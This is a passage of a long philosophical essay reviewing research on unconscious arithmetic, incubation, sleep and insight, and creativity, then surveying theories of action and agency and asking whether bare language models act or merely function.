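Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) reported in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* that people can solve sums they can't see. The researchers showed a sum such as 9 − 3 − 4 to one eye while colourful patterns flashed in front of the other, which can keep the sum out of awareness for a couple of seconds. Then a visible number appeared and the participant read it aloud. People were slightly quicker when the number was the answer to the hidden sum, by about 15 thousandths of a second in the first such experiment. This happened with subtractions in two experiments but not with additions, although additions are easier. A later experiment with simpler additions and a different task did find an effect. People made mistakes on 3.2% of trials when the hidden sum had the same answer as the visible sum, and on 4.4% when it didn't.

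The main doubt is whether the participants counted as unaware really were. After the first of these experiments, participants saw the masked sums again and said whether the first digit was odd or even. Shanks points out in *Regressive research* (2017) that 34 of the 42 participants scored above chance, so most had probably seen something. Sklar and colleagues excluded the 25 people who did significantly better than chance or said that they had seen the sums, and analysed the other 17.

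A score on such an awareness test depends partly on luck. The low scorers will include people who saw something but guessed badly, and that bad luck won't affect their performance on the reading task. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Shanks simulated 200 participants using a model in which a sum could have no effect on anyone who was truly unaware of it, then picked out the low scorers. They still showed a gain of about 11 milliseconds. Sklar and colleagues could still be right, but their result is what one might expect even if nobody can do sums unconsciously.

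Attempts to repeat the experiment have produced conflicting results. Andrew Karpinski and colleagues tested 94 people and reported an effect for addition but not for subtraction, the reverse of the main original finding. The psychologists Moors and Hesselmann then found a coding error in the data, and the addition effect vanished when they corrected it, as Snopes (2017) reports. Karpinski withdrew the paper, and his letter to the journal appears in Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017). A later version, *A direct replication*, reports weak evidence for subtraction. Moors and Hesselmann also reanalysed the original experiment's data and thought the evidence was inconclusive.

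In *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, Tal and Mudrik (2024) ran a much better test of a related claim, which came from a 2012 experiment by François Ric and Dominique Muller in which even the instruction to add was invisible. Tal and Mudrik flashed a masked word, "add" or "feel", followed by two masked digits. Participants then had to say whether a visible character was a letter or a digit. If they had followed an unseen "add", they should have recognised a 5 faster after an unseen 2 and 3. The 126 people analysed showed no such advantage, and the data favoured no effect by about seven to one. A second experiment, with another 126 people, used a procedure closer to the original, but the masking worked less well. People who said they had seen nothing could still pick out the right instruction 58% of the time. Even so, Tal and Mudrik found no sign that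 anyone had added.

The average effect could be zero because the hidden digits sped some people up and slowed others down. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (2025) rejects this explanation, as its title indicates.

There is more support for simpler operations. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* (2024) describes experiments in which people were faster to judge whether a visible number was above or below 5 if an unseen number just before it was on the same side of 5. It also cites studies in which people seem to have combined two unseen numbers. Tal and Mudrik mention an experiment by Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene in which people could perform one elementary operation on an unseen digit but couldn't use the result in a second operation. Even these findings call for some caution, because Zerweck, Kao and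 colleagues (2021) argue in *Number processing outside awareness?* that researchers often infer unconscious processing without checking whether their test of awareness was as sensitive as their test of the effect.

All these experiments used numbers that people never saw. In ordinary mental arithmetic, people know the question but aren't aware of everything that happens next. An adult asked for 7 × 8 thinks of 56 without any experience of looking it up. For longer sums, people usually work through the intermediate results consciously, and nobody has shown convincingly that they can reach the answer otherwise.

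### Putting a problem aside

Poincaré expected more from unconscious invention than from unconscious calculation. Psychologists use the term incubation for setting a problem aside and coming back to it later. In 2009 Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined 117 studies of incubation and found that a break helps by about 0.3 of a standard deviation on average, a fairly small effect. It helped most with tasks that call for many different ideas, such as listing uses for a brick. It also helped more when people had spent longer on the problem beforehand, as Poincaré would have predicted.

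None of this shows that anyone was working on the problem during the break. People may come back rested, forget a wrong approach they were stuck on, or think about the problem now and then without mentioning it. Sio and Ormerod also found that breaks helped less when people spent them on a demanding task. This counts against the idea of a separate unconscious process, which should continue however busy the person is. With word puzzles, an easy task helped more than rest, perhaps because people who are resting keep going back to the same wrong answer.

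The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made the bolder claim that people make complicated choices better by thinking unconsciously, and Bayesian Spectacles presents Poincaré as its forerunner. In a 2006 experiment, Dijksterhuis and colleagues gave people twelve facts about each of four cars, then either let them think for four minutes or distracted them with anagrams. The distracted people chose the best car more often, and the researchers credited unconscious thought. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 399 people in 2015 and found no advantage from distraction. They also reviewed the earlier studies and found that the positive results came mostly from small samples.

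Dijksterhuis had a similar theory about creativity. He and Teun Meurs asked people to invent names for pasta after showing them five examples that ended in "i". People who had concentrated on the task mostly kept to that ending, while those who had been busy with something else used other endings more often. They might have been more original, or they might just have lost track of the examples. In a 2012 study by Simone Ritter and colleagues, distracted people had no more creative ideas than people who had been thinking, but they were better at picking out their best one. This would fit Poincaré's view that people select unconsciously, but given the problems with the car experiments, it would be good to see the result repeated in a large sample.

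### Sleep and a hidden rule

Much of the research on sleep and insight uses a puzzle called the number reduction task. Participants get a string of eight digits, each a 1, 4 or 9, and work from left to right. If the first two digits are the same, they write that digit; if they differ, they write the third one. They then apply the same rules to the digit they just wrote and the next digit in the string. For example, 1 4 4 9 1 9 1 9 gives 9, 1, 4, 9, 9, 4, 1. The last response is the solution. Nobody tells the participants that the last three responses always mirror the three before them. The second response is therefore always the same as the solution, and anyone who notices this can stop after two steps.

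In 2004 Ullrich Wagner and colleagues trained people on the task and tested them again eight hours later. Of the 22 people who slept in between, 13 found the rule, compared with 5 of 22 in each of two groups that stayed awake, one overnight and one during the day. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013), a review that Wagner co-wrote, describes this as tripling a base rate of about 20%.

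In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021) tested whether merely dozing off would be enough. The inventor Thomas Edison supposedly napped holding metal balls that would drop and wake him in time to catch his ideas. Participants tried the number task, then reclined in a dark room for 20 minutes holding a light plastic bottle. Recordings of brain activity showed who had stayed awake, who had entered only the lightest stage of sleep (N1) and who had gone on to the next stage (N2). The N1 group averaged about a minute in that stage.

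*N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments in a perceptual insight task* (Löwe, Petzka and colleagues, 2025) followed the same procedure with a different puzzle. Participants learned which button to press for a cloud of moving dots. The direction of movement was often hard to see. Partway through, the colour of the dots also began to indicate the correct button, but participants weren't told this.

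| During the nap | Found the number rule (Lacaux and colleagues) | Found the colour rule (Löwe and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed awake | 15 of 49 (31%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Light sleep only (N1) | 20 of 24 (83%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Deeper sleep (N2) | 2 of 14 (14%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The results for deeper sleep point in opposite directions. Löwe and colleagues preregistered the prediction that N1 would help and N2 would not, but neither part held. The studies used different puzzles, which may explain the conflict. The groups were also small and based on how people happened to sleep, so people who doze lightly may differ in other ways from people who don't.

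People in the first study found the rule while awake and doing the task again, after an average of 94 more trials, so they didn't wake up with the answer. Whether they had reported dreamlike images when the bottle fell made no difference. If sleep helped, it seems to have made them readier to notice the rule later.

Recent sleep research supports the same conclusion. *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* (2026) tested people on a riddle before and after a 90-minute break. Compared with staying awake, REM sleep, the stage best known for vivid dreams, linked distant concepts more closely and weakened strong associations that were irrelevant to the solution. But REM sleep alone didn't make people more likely to solve the riddle, so a mind can apparently reorganize ideas in a promising way without producing an answer.

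People who dream about a task they are learning tend to do better at it afterwards, according to research summarised in *Experimentally inducing dreams of remote emotional memory* (2025), but they may dream about it because they are already learning it well. To find out whether the dreams themselves help, researchers would have to control what people dream about. Haar Horowitz, Konkoly and colleagues (2026) tried this in a pilot study, *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset can influence later dream content*, using spoken prompts as people fell asleep.

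A solution found in a dream would be a poor example of creation without awareness. Dreams are experiences, so the dreamer is phenomenally conscious. She usually lacks self-awareness, though, since she doesn't know that she is dreaming, let alone that she is working on a problem.

### Guitarists counting backwards

Roy Baumeister, Brandon Schmeichel and Nathan DeWall argued in 2014 that creativity requires consciousness. They accept that ideas often start unconsciously, but think that turning them into a creative product takes conscious thought. In one of their experiments, jazz guitarists improvised solos while counting backwards in sixes. Judges rated these solos as less creative than ones the guitarists played without such a heavy mental load. If the music had come from unconscious processes, counting should not have made it worse, and might have improved it by keeping conscious thought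 from interfering.

The experiment is good evidence that improvising takes attention and working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind and use them. It is weaker evidence about consciousness, because the load reduced the attention the guitarists could give to the music, but they were conscious throughout and presumably heard every note. Some theories hold that attention, working memory and consciousness are closely connected, but one would need such a theory to draw a conclusion about consciousness from the solos.

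More deliberate control doesn't always improve improvisation. In 2016 David Rosen and colleagues applied a weak electric current to jazz pianists' heads, over a frontal area of the brain involved in deliberate control. The current improved novices' improvisations but made experts' worse. That fits Simon and Young, who are very experienced, better than it fits Baumeister's guitarists.

### From an unconscious step to creation without awareness

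Langland-Hassan takes the songwriters' reports as part of a strong case that creativity doesn't in general require consciousness. If a good line can come to Simon when he hasn't consciously composed it, then creating a line doesn't require composing it consciously. But the reports give much weaker support to the idea that creation can happen with no awareness at all, because the creator is still aware during other parts of the process. Simon has listened to songs all his life, hears the line when it comes and decides whether to keep it. Poincaré chose the problem, worked on it for two weeks, saw on the omnibus that he had found something and proved it in Caen.

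Poincaré was conscious before and after the unconscious step, but we also can't infer from this that his experiences contributed to the discovery. His two weeks of effort filled his memory with ideas to combine, and perhaps anything that put the same ideas there would have worked as well. On the omnibus he had to recognise a good idea and be able to use it, which requires access consciousness. This doesn't settle whether he also needed the feeling of certainty, though some theories of creativity do make experience essential.

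Agency is a separate question from awareness. Poincaré had been trying to solve his problem, though he wasn't working on it when the solution came to him. The participants in the sleep experiments wanted to finish quickly, but nobody had told them there was a rule, so those who found it weren't looking for it. Such a discovery is unintended but not necessarily accidental.

The evidence for mental work outside awareness is strongest for generating ideas. Anyone can observe this without an experiment by trying to name an animal beginning with "b". A word comes to mind, and they can't say how it got there. The same is true when people think hard and deliberately. Simon's contrast between lines he makes up and lines he receives may therefore be mostly about how much he directs his thinking.

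It is less clear whether choosing among ideas happens outside awareness. Poincaré inferred that people reject silly combinations unconsciously, since they don't consciously consider thousands of them one by one. But few such combinations may form in the first place, because a mathematician's training affects which ideas bring others to mind. The choices that songwriters describe, such as whether to keep a line, are mostly conscious.

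People seem to depend on awareness most when they check their work. Checking a proof means holding one result in mind and using it to get the next, and the experiments with masked numbers give little reason to think that people can do this unconsciously. This limitation may be specific to humans. The Lean kernel checked every step of the Riemann proof, and nothing in how it works suggests that it was aware of doing so.

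## What separates functioning intelligently from acting?

The Lean kernel meets the standards of its task almost perfectly, as does a good clock. In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) pointed out that we don't call a clock intelligent, or a circus seal that performs its tricks flawlessly. He wrote that "to be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them."

Ryle used "applying a criterion" to mean trying to get something right. People who work carefully are ready to notice and correct their slips, to improve on what went well and to learn from other people's examples. This readiness needn't show on any one occasion. A clown who trips on purpose may move just as a clumsy man does. Ryle thought the clown gives only one performance, with no second one hidden in his head, and differs from the clumsy man in having a skill. A skill is a disposition, so it includes what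 the clown would have done in other circumstances, such as waiting to fall if the children in his audience had been looking the other way.

Ryle uses a regress to argue against the hidden performance. Suppose that doing something intelligently always required considering a suitable rule first. People can also consider rules stupidly, as a hero on a riverbank would if he called a recipe to mind. So the hero would have to work out how to choose a rule, and before that how to work that out, and he would never get into the water. Some intelligent performances must therefore do without this step. A witty person can make good jokes and spot bad ones without being able to state any principle of humour. On this view, people can apply a standard without being able to state it, and Boden describes composers and the rules of their style in the same way.

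The distinction excludes fewer machines than the clock example suggests. A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room, but if its sensor drifts, it holds the room at the wrong temperature without detecting the error. A chess program that learns from its own games changes how it plays when its moves turn out badly. Ryle reserved "intelligent" for "the persons responsible for their performances", but his list of what such persons are ready to do doesn't obviously exclude the program.

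The contrast also leaves open what an action is. Someone who absent-mindedly puts the kettle in the fridge has acted, though not intelligently. The pupil of the eye adjusts to light very precisely, but that isn't something anyone does.

### Reasons and causes

Elizabeth Anscombe proposed a test for intentional action in *Intention* (1957). As Wong explains in *Interrogating artificial agency*, Anscombe holds that an action is intentional if and only if the agent is in a position to say, from the agent's own point of view, why they are doing it. The agent need not have worked out the answer beforehand.

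In Anscombe's example, a man is pumping water into the tank of a house. If someone asks why he is moving his arm up and down, he can say he is working the pump, and if they ask why he is doing that, he can say he is filling the tank. Each answer describes the same activity more broadly, and together they show what it is for. A person can also reject the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that" or "my arm just jerked". Someone who says "No particular reason" doesn't reject it, because they accept that there could have been a reason. The snowboarder could explain why she turned left, but she would have to reject the question of why she was drawing a pattern.

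An event can be intentional under one description and not under another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, you turn on a light, which alerts a burglar you didn't know was there. On the standard conception of action, alerting the burglar is still an action, because the event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". An event that isn't intentional under any description, such as a snowflake freezing, is not an action.

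Donald Davidson added an account of what "because" means when people explain what they did. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he took a reason to be a desire, or some other favourable attitude, together with a belief that the action would serve it. Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but for a different reason. A guest who leaves a party early may be bored and also have a babysitter to relieve. Both would justify leaving, but perhaps she left only because of the babysitter. Davidson thought her reason for leaving was the one that caused her to leave. The standard theory of action generalises this. Something is an intentional action if mental states that make sense of it from the agent's point of view cause it "in the right way".

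Davidson himself gave the best-known example of the wrong way. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His desire and belief have caused exactly the movement they would have justified, but they did so by frightening him, so letting go wasn't something he did.

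Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. One proposed repair requires the intention to control the details of the movement while it is under way. If the climber had acted on a decision to let the rope out slowly, it would have gone out slowly, but his nerves would have opened his hand whatever he had decided. Davidson was pessimistic about spelling out how the desire and the belief must cause the movement, and suggested that the theory gives only necessary conditions for acting. The repair seems promising, but it relies mostly on control during the movement, which raises the question of whether the desire and the belief are needed at all.

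### Frankfurt's spider

In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) argues that philosophers who take human intentional action as their model struggle to give any positive account of more elementary forms of agency. She therefore also considers the minimal conditions that simpler behaviour must meet to count as agency. Harry Frankfurt took a similar approach in "The Problem of Action" (1978).

Frankfurt thought causal theories were wrong to define action by what happened beforehand. On his account, a movement is an action if the agent guides it as it happens. Guiding doesn't require constant intervention. A driver coasting downhill may touch neither pedal because he is happy with the car's speed, but he is still in control because he is ready to intervene. The climber isn't guiding his fingers, so his case isn't a counterexample to this account. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* therefore treats guidance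 as an alternative to causal theories, whereas the repair described above would make guidance part of a causal theory.

Frankfurt supported this with an argument about spiders. When a spider walks, it moves its legs. If a boy ties threads to the legs and pulls them through the same pattern, the legs move but the spider doesn't move them. According to the passages that *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* quotes, he held that the same contrast exists in people. He also thought that spiders have no intentions or reasons, so intentions and reasons can't be what separates an action from a mere happening.

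Both of his premises are open to question. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* describes *Portia*, a jumping spider that stalks other spiders and will take a detour to reach its prey even when the route at first takes it out of sight of the prey, which looks a lot like following a plan. The lecture also quotes the philosopher Denis Buehler, who thinks that spiders very likely lack intentions made up of concepts, but that many animals without such intentions still control what they do flexibly. If spiders have intentions of some simpler kind, the standard theory may cover them after all. A defender of Davidson could also deny that the contrast is the same in both species, and say that a walking person does everything a walking spider does and something more.

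Even so, any account of action ought to explain the difference the threads make to the spider, and we can see that difference without first deciding what spiders think. Frankfurt's account has more trouble with the pupil of the eye. He accepted that the pupil's movements serve a purpose and are guided, but he said that a mechanism in the person guides them, not the person. We have a rough idea of what that distinction means for people. It is harder to say what makes guidance the spider's own, since every part of a spider is a mechanism too.

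### Organisms and their norms

Burge (2009) argues in *Primitive agency and natural norms* that an action comes from the whole organism. A paramecium, which is a single cell, acts when it swims or turns its body so that its gullet faces food, but not when proteins pass through its membrane. Shivering and coughing are useful, but they aren't normally actions because they don't come from what he calls the individual's central behavioural capacities.

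In an animal with a brain, one can roughly identify these capacities with control by the central nervous system. A paramecium has no nervous system, so it is unclear what its centre is. The cell's nucleus doesn't qualify, because it helps to regulate nearly everything in the cell, including processes Burge doesn't count as actions. He offered his description as a guide to the examples, not a definition, so this problem points to a gap in his theory rather than refuting it.

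Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, do offer a definition. They set three conditions, and think that anything that meets all three is an agent:

- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by constantly rebuilding itself and its membrane. A desk with its lamp and computer is one system only because someone finds it useful to group them.
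- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is itself a source of what passes between it and its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** The system regulates the interaction according to a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by that norm. Planets can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

The second condition needs care, because agents often let the world do most of the work. A gliding bird spends little energy, and a diver who has jumped off a cliff falls almost exactly like someone who slipped. Barandiaran and colleagues express the difference in three equations:

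dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that determine how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the change in each state depends on both states. In the third, the system changes some of the conditions, *p*, over a period *T*, which the environment typically doesn't do. When the diver jumps, her muscles end the ground's support. Gravity then pulls her down, but she brought about the change in conditions.

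Their examples show why each condition matters. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body but follows no norm, so it isn't an action. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits by its own standards, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions because it is a self-maintaining individual, it does the swimming, and it will die if it goes the wrong way often enough.

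According to Barandiaran and colleagues, a robot usually fails the criteria of individuality and normativity because people decide where it begins and ends and what counts as its doing well. The mechanical tortoise in Jefferson's lecture would fail for the same reason, so their notion of minimal agency is narrower than one that requires only goal-directed activity by a whole system. They don't say that only living things can be agents, though, and they allow for norms that an agent acquires from its habits or its culture, which they need to explain a hunger strike. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) extends the account from the first protocells to human autonomy.

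None of this requires a bacterium to think. Fulda likewise places bacteria between automata and thinkers, because they adapt too well to be mere machines but can't respond to reasons as open-endedly as thinkers can. Some biologists reply that natural selection explains why organisms behave as if they had goals, and that calling them agents adds nothing testable.

### What an internal state means to the system

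Dretske's argument that machines don't add is part of a wider theory he set out in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). When an internal state makes a body move, Dretske distinguishes what set the movement off from why that state produces that movement rather than another. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the boiler. The bend indicates that the room is cold and controls the boiler for that reason, but only because an engineer understood what the bend indicates and connected it to the switch. In a plant, natural selection established the connection between internal state and movement.

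Learning changes this, in Dretske's view. A bird that eats a monarch butterfly gets sick and afterwards avoids such butterflies. The sight of the wings now controls the bird's behaviour because of what it indicated in that bird's own past, not because an engineer designed the response or the bird inherited it. Dretske thought acting for reasons begins with this kind of learning.

The theory gives a clear sense in which a reason can belong to the system itself, but learning seems to be the wrong test for action. Rabbits can learn to blink at a tone that comes before a puff of air, and a learned blink is hardly more of an action than an unlearned one. A newly hatched turtle heads for the sea without having learned to, yet it seems to be acting.

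### Agency by degrees

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that no single line will do. He describes each system by a profile on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness means that there are states the system reaches or keeps up across many situations, despite disturbances. A chess engine has it, because it helps to predict the engine's moves if one supposes that it aims to capture a queen. A pocket calculator lacks it.
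- Autonomy means starting activity without someone else's prompting and, at higher levels, relying on what the system has learned more than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy means affecting the world without a human in between. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have little of it but plenty of the rest.
- Planning means making choices that depend on one another over time. Dung counts it only when the system has learned that one outcome is useful for getting another.
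- Intentionality means acting for reasons. Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and to endorse or revise them, is enough for this.

Only goal-directedness is essential to agency. A robot that chose its movements at random would move on its own and affect the world, but Dung would not count it as an agent. Experiments can test for a stronger form of goal-directedness. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for sugar pellets, then take it away from the lever and make it sick after it eats them, so that it likes them less. If the rat then presses less, even before pressing has brought it another pellet, its pressing depended on how much it valued the pellets. If it presses as much as before, it is pressing out of habit.

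On this scheme, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so many pairs can't be ranked. A bacterium starts its own activity and affects the physical world, but it can't plan. AlphaGo looked ahead through possible games, but it could only play Go and needed people to place the stones. Neither has more agency, and Dung considers that more informative than a yes or no answer.

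Dung's flexible scheme makes the lowest level of agency very easy to reach, because it follows Dennett in crediting a system with a goal when doing so helps to predict, understand or control what the system does. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is stricter and treats one property as essential, the ability to model the results of one's possible actions. A chess program that searches through possible moves seems to have this ability, while a bacterium probably doesn't.

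### Five cases

The table applies the main accounts to five cases. Some verdicts are inferences from an account whose author never discussed the case.

| Account | Thermostat | Plant turning to the light | Walking spider | Sleepwalker who opens the fridge | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | No | No | No, on the usual reading | No: she doesn't know what she is doing | No |
| Davidson | No | No | No: it lacks beliefs | Perhaps, if a desire and a belief cause it in the right way | No |
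| Frankfurt | No | Unclear | Yes | Probably: she steers round the chairs | Unclear |
| Burge | No | No: plants don't behave | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | Arguably yes | Yes | Probably | No: people supply its goals |
| Dretske | No: an engineer wired it | No: evolution wired it | Only where learning has shaped what it does | Yes: she learned where the fridge is | Only if it learned how to play |
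| Dung | Barely, if at all | Yes, minimally | Yes | Yes, though she can't reflect on her reasons | Yes, minimally |

Anscombe complicates the usual reading of her view by saying that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, although nobody can ask the cat "Why?" Davidson's account is stricter. It excludes every animal except humans, because he thought that only creatures with a language have beliefs.

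The accounts disagree most sharply about the plant and the chess program. For Barandiaran and colleagues, light is good for the plant whatever anyone thinks about it, whereas losing a game does the program no harm. For Dretske, a program that taught itself to play has a better claim to agency than the plant, because its own history shaped its responses, which isn't true of the plant. Dung accepts both as agents, since he doesn't ask where a goal came from. The dispute is over what would make a goal the system's own, and more facts about plants or chess programs won't settle it.

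Wong distinguishes between asking whether a system is an agent and asking whether a particular piece of its behaviour is an action. The sleepwalker is clearly an agent, so we want to know whether she is acting while she sleepwalks, whereas with the thermostat we want to know whether it could ever act. Anscombe, Davidson and Frankfurt wrote mostly about actions, and mostly about those of healthy adults. That may be why guidance gives a plausible answer for the sleepwalker but no clear answer for the program. Guidance requires an agent who does the guiding, and Frankfurt didn't set out to say what kinds of thing could be agents.

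Some of the disagreement is only verbal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard theory is compatible with simpler kinds of agency if we read it as a theory of intentional agency alone. Davidson and Burge can then both be right about the spider. But Dretske would still disagree with Barandiaran and colleagues about whose goals the chess program pursues, however many kinds of agency we distinguish.

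### Can something act without being aware?

Awareness without action is common. A person with a tremor feels it, and the climber is aware of his hand loosening. Action without awareness is harder to establish, partly because the feeling of acting is a poor guide to whether one is acting.

Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, separates the experience of controlling one's actions from the facts about who did what. Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley showed in 1999 that the two can differ. A participant and a confederate of the experimenters jointly moved a pointer over small pictures while the participant heard words such as "swan" through headphones. On some trials the confederate forced the pointer to stop on the swan, and participants were more inclined to say they had intended the stop if they had heard the word just before it. People using a Ouija board make the opposite mistake when they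 push the pointer and sincerely deny it.

Wegner concluded that conscious intentions precede actions without causing them. That goes too far, since a feeling that is sometimes wrong may still usually be right. Benjamin Libet's 1985 experiment seemed to give stronger support, but it tested movements that are unlike most actions. He asked people to make a small movement whenever they felt the urge, and found that electrical activity in the brain began to build up about a third of a second before the time they gave for feeling the urge. But they had consciously agreed to make such movements when they sat down. They also had no reason to move at one moment instead of another, and in a model that Aaron Schurger and colleagues tested in 2012, random fluctuations in the brain determine the timing in that situation.

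A more ordinary example is a cook who adds spice to a stew. Davidson thought that she acts intentionally even if she doesn't think about the taste, provided that she would have reasoned her way to adding the spice if she had been aware of her desire and belief. Few philosophers would accept that *all* our actions might be like this. And the cook is conscious, so the example shows only that an action doesn't need a conscious reason behind it. Dung goes further, because none of his five dimensions mentions experience. A system could in principle get the highest score on all of them and feel nothing, though he leaves open whether such a system is possible under the laws of nature.

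The sleepwalker tests these views better than the cook does. In 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house and killed his mother-in-law. His defence was that he had been asleep throughout. The jury acquitted him, and the courts treated what he did as involuntary. Yet he must have steered and braked on the way, which is clearly guidance. One can reply that the law was concerned with blame, and that Parks acted but wasn't responsible. We also don't know how unaware sleepwalkers are. Some later report dreamlike images, so they may have experiences and lack only the knowledge of what they are really doing.

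For Anscombe, intentional action requires that knowledge. A man is pumping intentionally only if he knows, without watching his arm, that he is pumping. Davidson objected with the case of a man who presses hard as he writes on a pad to make ten carbon copies. He may doubt that the tenth will be legible, but if it is, he made it intentionally. The usual reply, which seems right, is that he at least knows he is writing and trying to make copies. This leaves Anscombe with the weaker but still plausible requirement that someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing under some description. But that requirement applies only to intentional action, so it gives no reason to deny that the spider acts in Frankfurt's sense.

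Searle gave a different argument, which would make experience necessary for acting. Someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O, so a desire represents its object in a particular way. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argued that facts about behaviour or brain cells can't determine which way that is, and that only consciousness can. On his view, an unconscious desire counts as a desire because it could become conscious, so a thing that could never be conscious has no desires. If acting requires desires and beliefs, such a thing can't act either.

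This resembles the puzzle about the half adder, whose voltages didn't determine what it computed. The same replies are possible here. A system's history of learning, or the way its states combine, may determine how it represents water. A system that had learned about water from rivers and about H₂O from chemistry books, and had never connected them, would behave differently towards the two labels. Searle would say that this difference still isn't a desire. But he would be relying on a view about what desires are, and someone who starts from Frankfurt's spider can reject his other premise, that acting requires desires and beliefs.

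Anscombe's argument is the stronger of the two, but the awareness it supports is self-awareness, and a system might represent what it is doing without experiencing it. Dung uses this distinction in his account of acting for reasons. Philosophers have often required that an agent be able to call her reasons consciously to mind, but Dung instead requires that she represent them as reasons and be able to revise them. This ability is demanding, but researchers can test for it.

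## Do present AI systems act, or only function?

Philosophers disagree about whether a chess program acts, even though it has one fixed aim. Language models are harder to classify, because the same model can answer one question and stop, or run for hours in an agentic AI system that edits files and tests programs. An argument about the model alone may not apply to the agentic system.

### The bare model

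A bare language model writes one word at a time, usually drawn at random from the likely ones. After it finishes an answer, it does nothing until somebody sends another prompt.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The model's only record of a conversation is the text, which it gets back at every step. They then apply the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran had earlier proposed with Di Paolo and Rohde:

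- The model lacks individuality because it doesn't produce or maintain itself. It isn't even clear whether "the model" means the text in process, the network's operations or the hardware.
- It lacks normativity because its standard of error comes from the people who trained it, and a wrong answer puts nothing of its own at risk.
- It has a little interactional asymmetry. A prompt sets off each answer, but every word the model writes changes what it responds to next.

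Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that the model carries out operations, which outsiders define by their end state, and doesn't perform actions.

Part of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that a model never notices a mistake unless someone prompts it to look, but current models often correct themselves partway through a problem. This doesn't affect their main argument, which is about where the standard of correctness comes from. But that argument depends on their theory of agency. They grant that if having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is hard to deny that language models are agents.

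In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) objects that a random draw among likely words is not a choice. That is true but doesn't settle much, because engineers can make the model always take the most likely word, and people would disagree just as much about whether it acts. Keshet's better point is that a model doesn't commit itself to what it says. A woman who promises to come at six gives herself a reason to turn up, but a bare model that writes the same promise will not be doing anything at six. However, Keshet is discussing the agency that moral responsibility requires, and simpler actions, such as a spider's walking, don't require commitments.

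Keshet also thinks that the meaning of a model's words is borrowed, as Dretske's defenders say about calculators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a reply by the philosopher Grindrod, who uses Millikan's theory to argue that the words have meaning because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if Grindrod is right, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally, because words can mean something without anyone meaning something by them.

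### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi agrees with the sceptics that present AI systems don't understand, but he still calls them agents. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) argues that language models use statistical processing of the form of texts to do what people do by understanding their meaning. In his view, technology has made it possible to act successfully without being intelligent. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a later lecture, he thinks that AI systems also lack intentions. The standard theory of action requires agents to have intentions, so Floridi must be using a less demanding notion of agency.

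In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defined an agent as a system that is part of an environment and initiates changes in it. They accepted that in this respect a person is no different from an earthquake. Van Lier replies in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* that "cause" or "force" would describe an earthquake just as well. She wants to keep "agent" for things that have some control over what they do, so that some of it is "up to" them.

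Van Lier's objection works against that definition alone, but Floridi and Sanders set further conditions. As Popa lists them in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an agent must interact with its environment, operate without outside control and learn from its interactions. An earthquake fails the last condition because it doesn't learn. A bare language model only just qualifies, because it adapts during a conversation but its connection strengths stay the same.

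Van Lier also argues that a language model doesn't produce meaningful text by itself. Someone has to choose the prompt, judge the answer and ask for corrections, so the agent is the person and the model together, and the person supplies the intelligence. This described the chatbots of 2023 fairly well, but it is less true of a system that works for hours on a single instruction, or of the model that found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. If giving an instruction made someone part of the agent, an employee who carried out a brief request wouldn't be acting alone either.

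Van Lier discusses a case closer to today's systems, the "self-driving laboratory", in which an AI system designs experiments and a robot carries them out. One can call the laboratory autonomous, because it does what only researchers used to do, or call it automation at a higher level, because people have largely fixed in advance how it forms hypotheses. She does not choose between these descriptions.

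### Learning from reward

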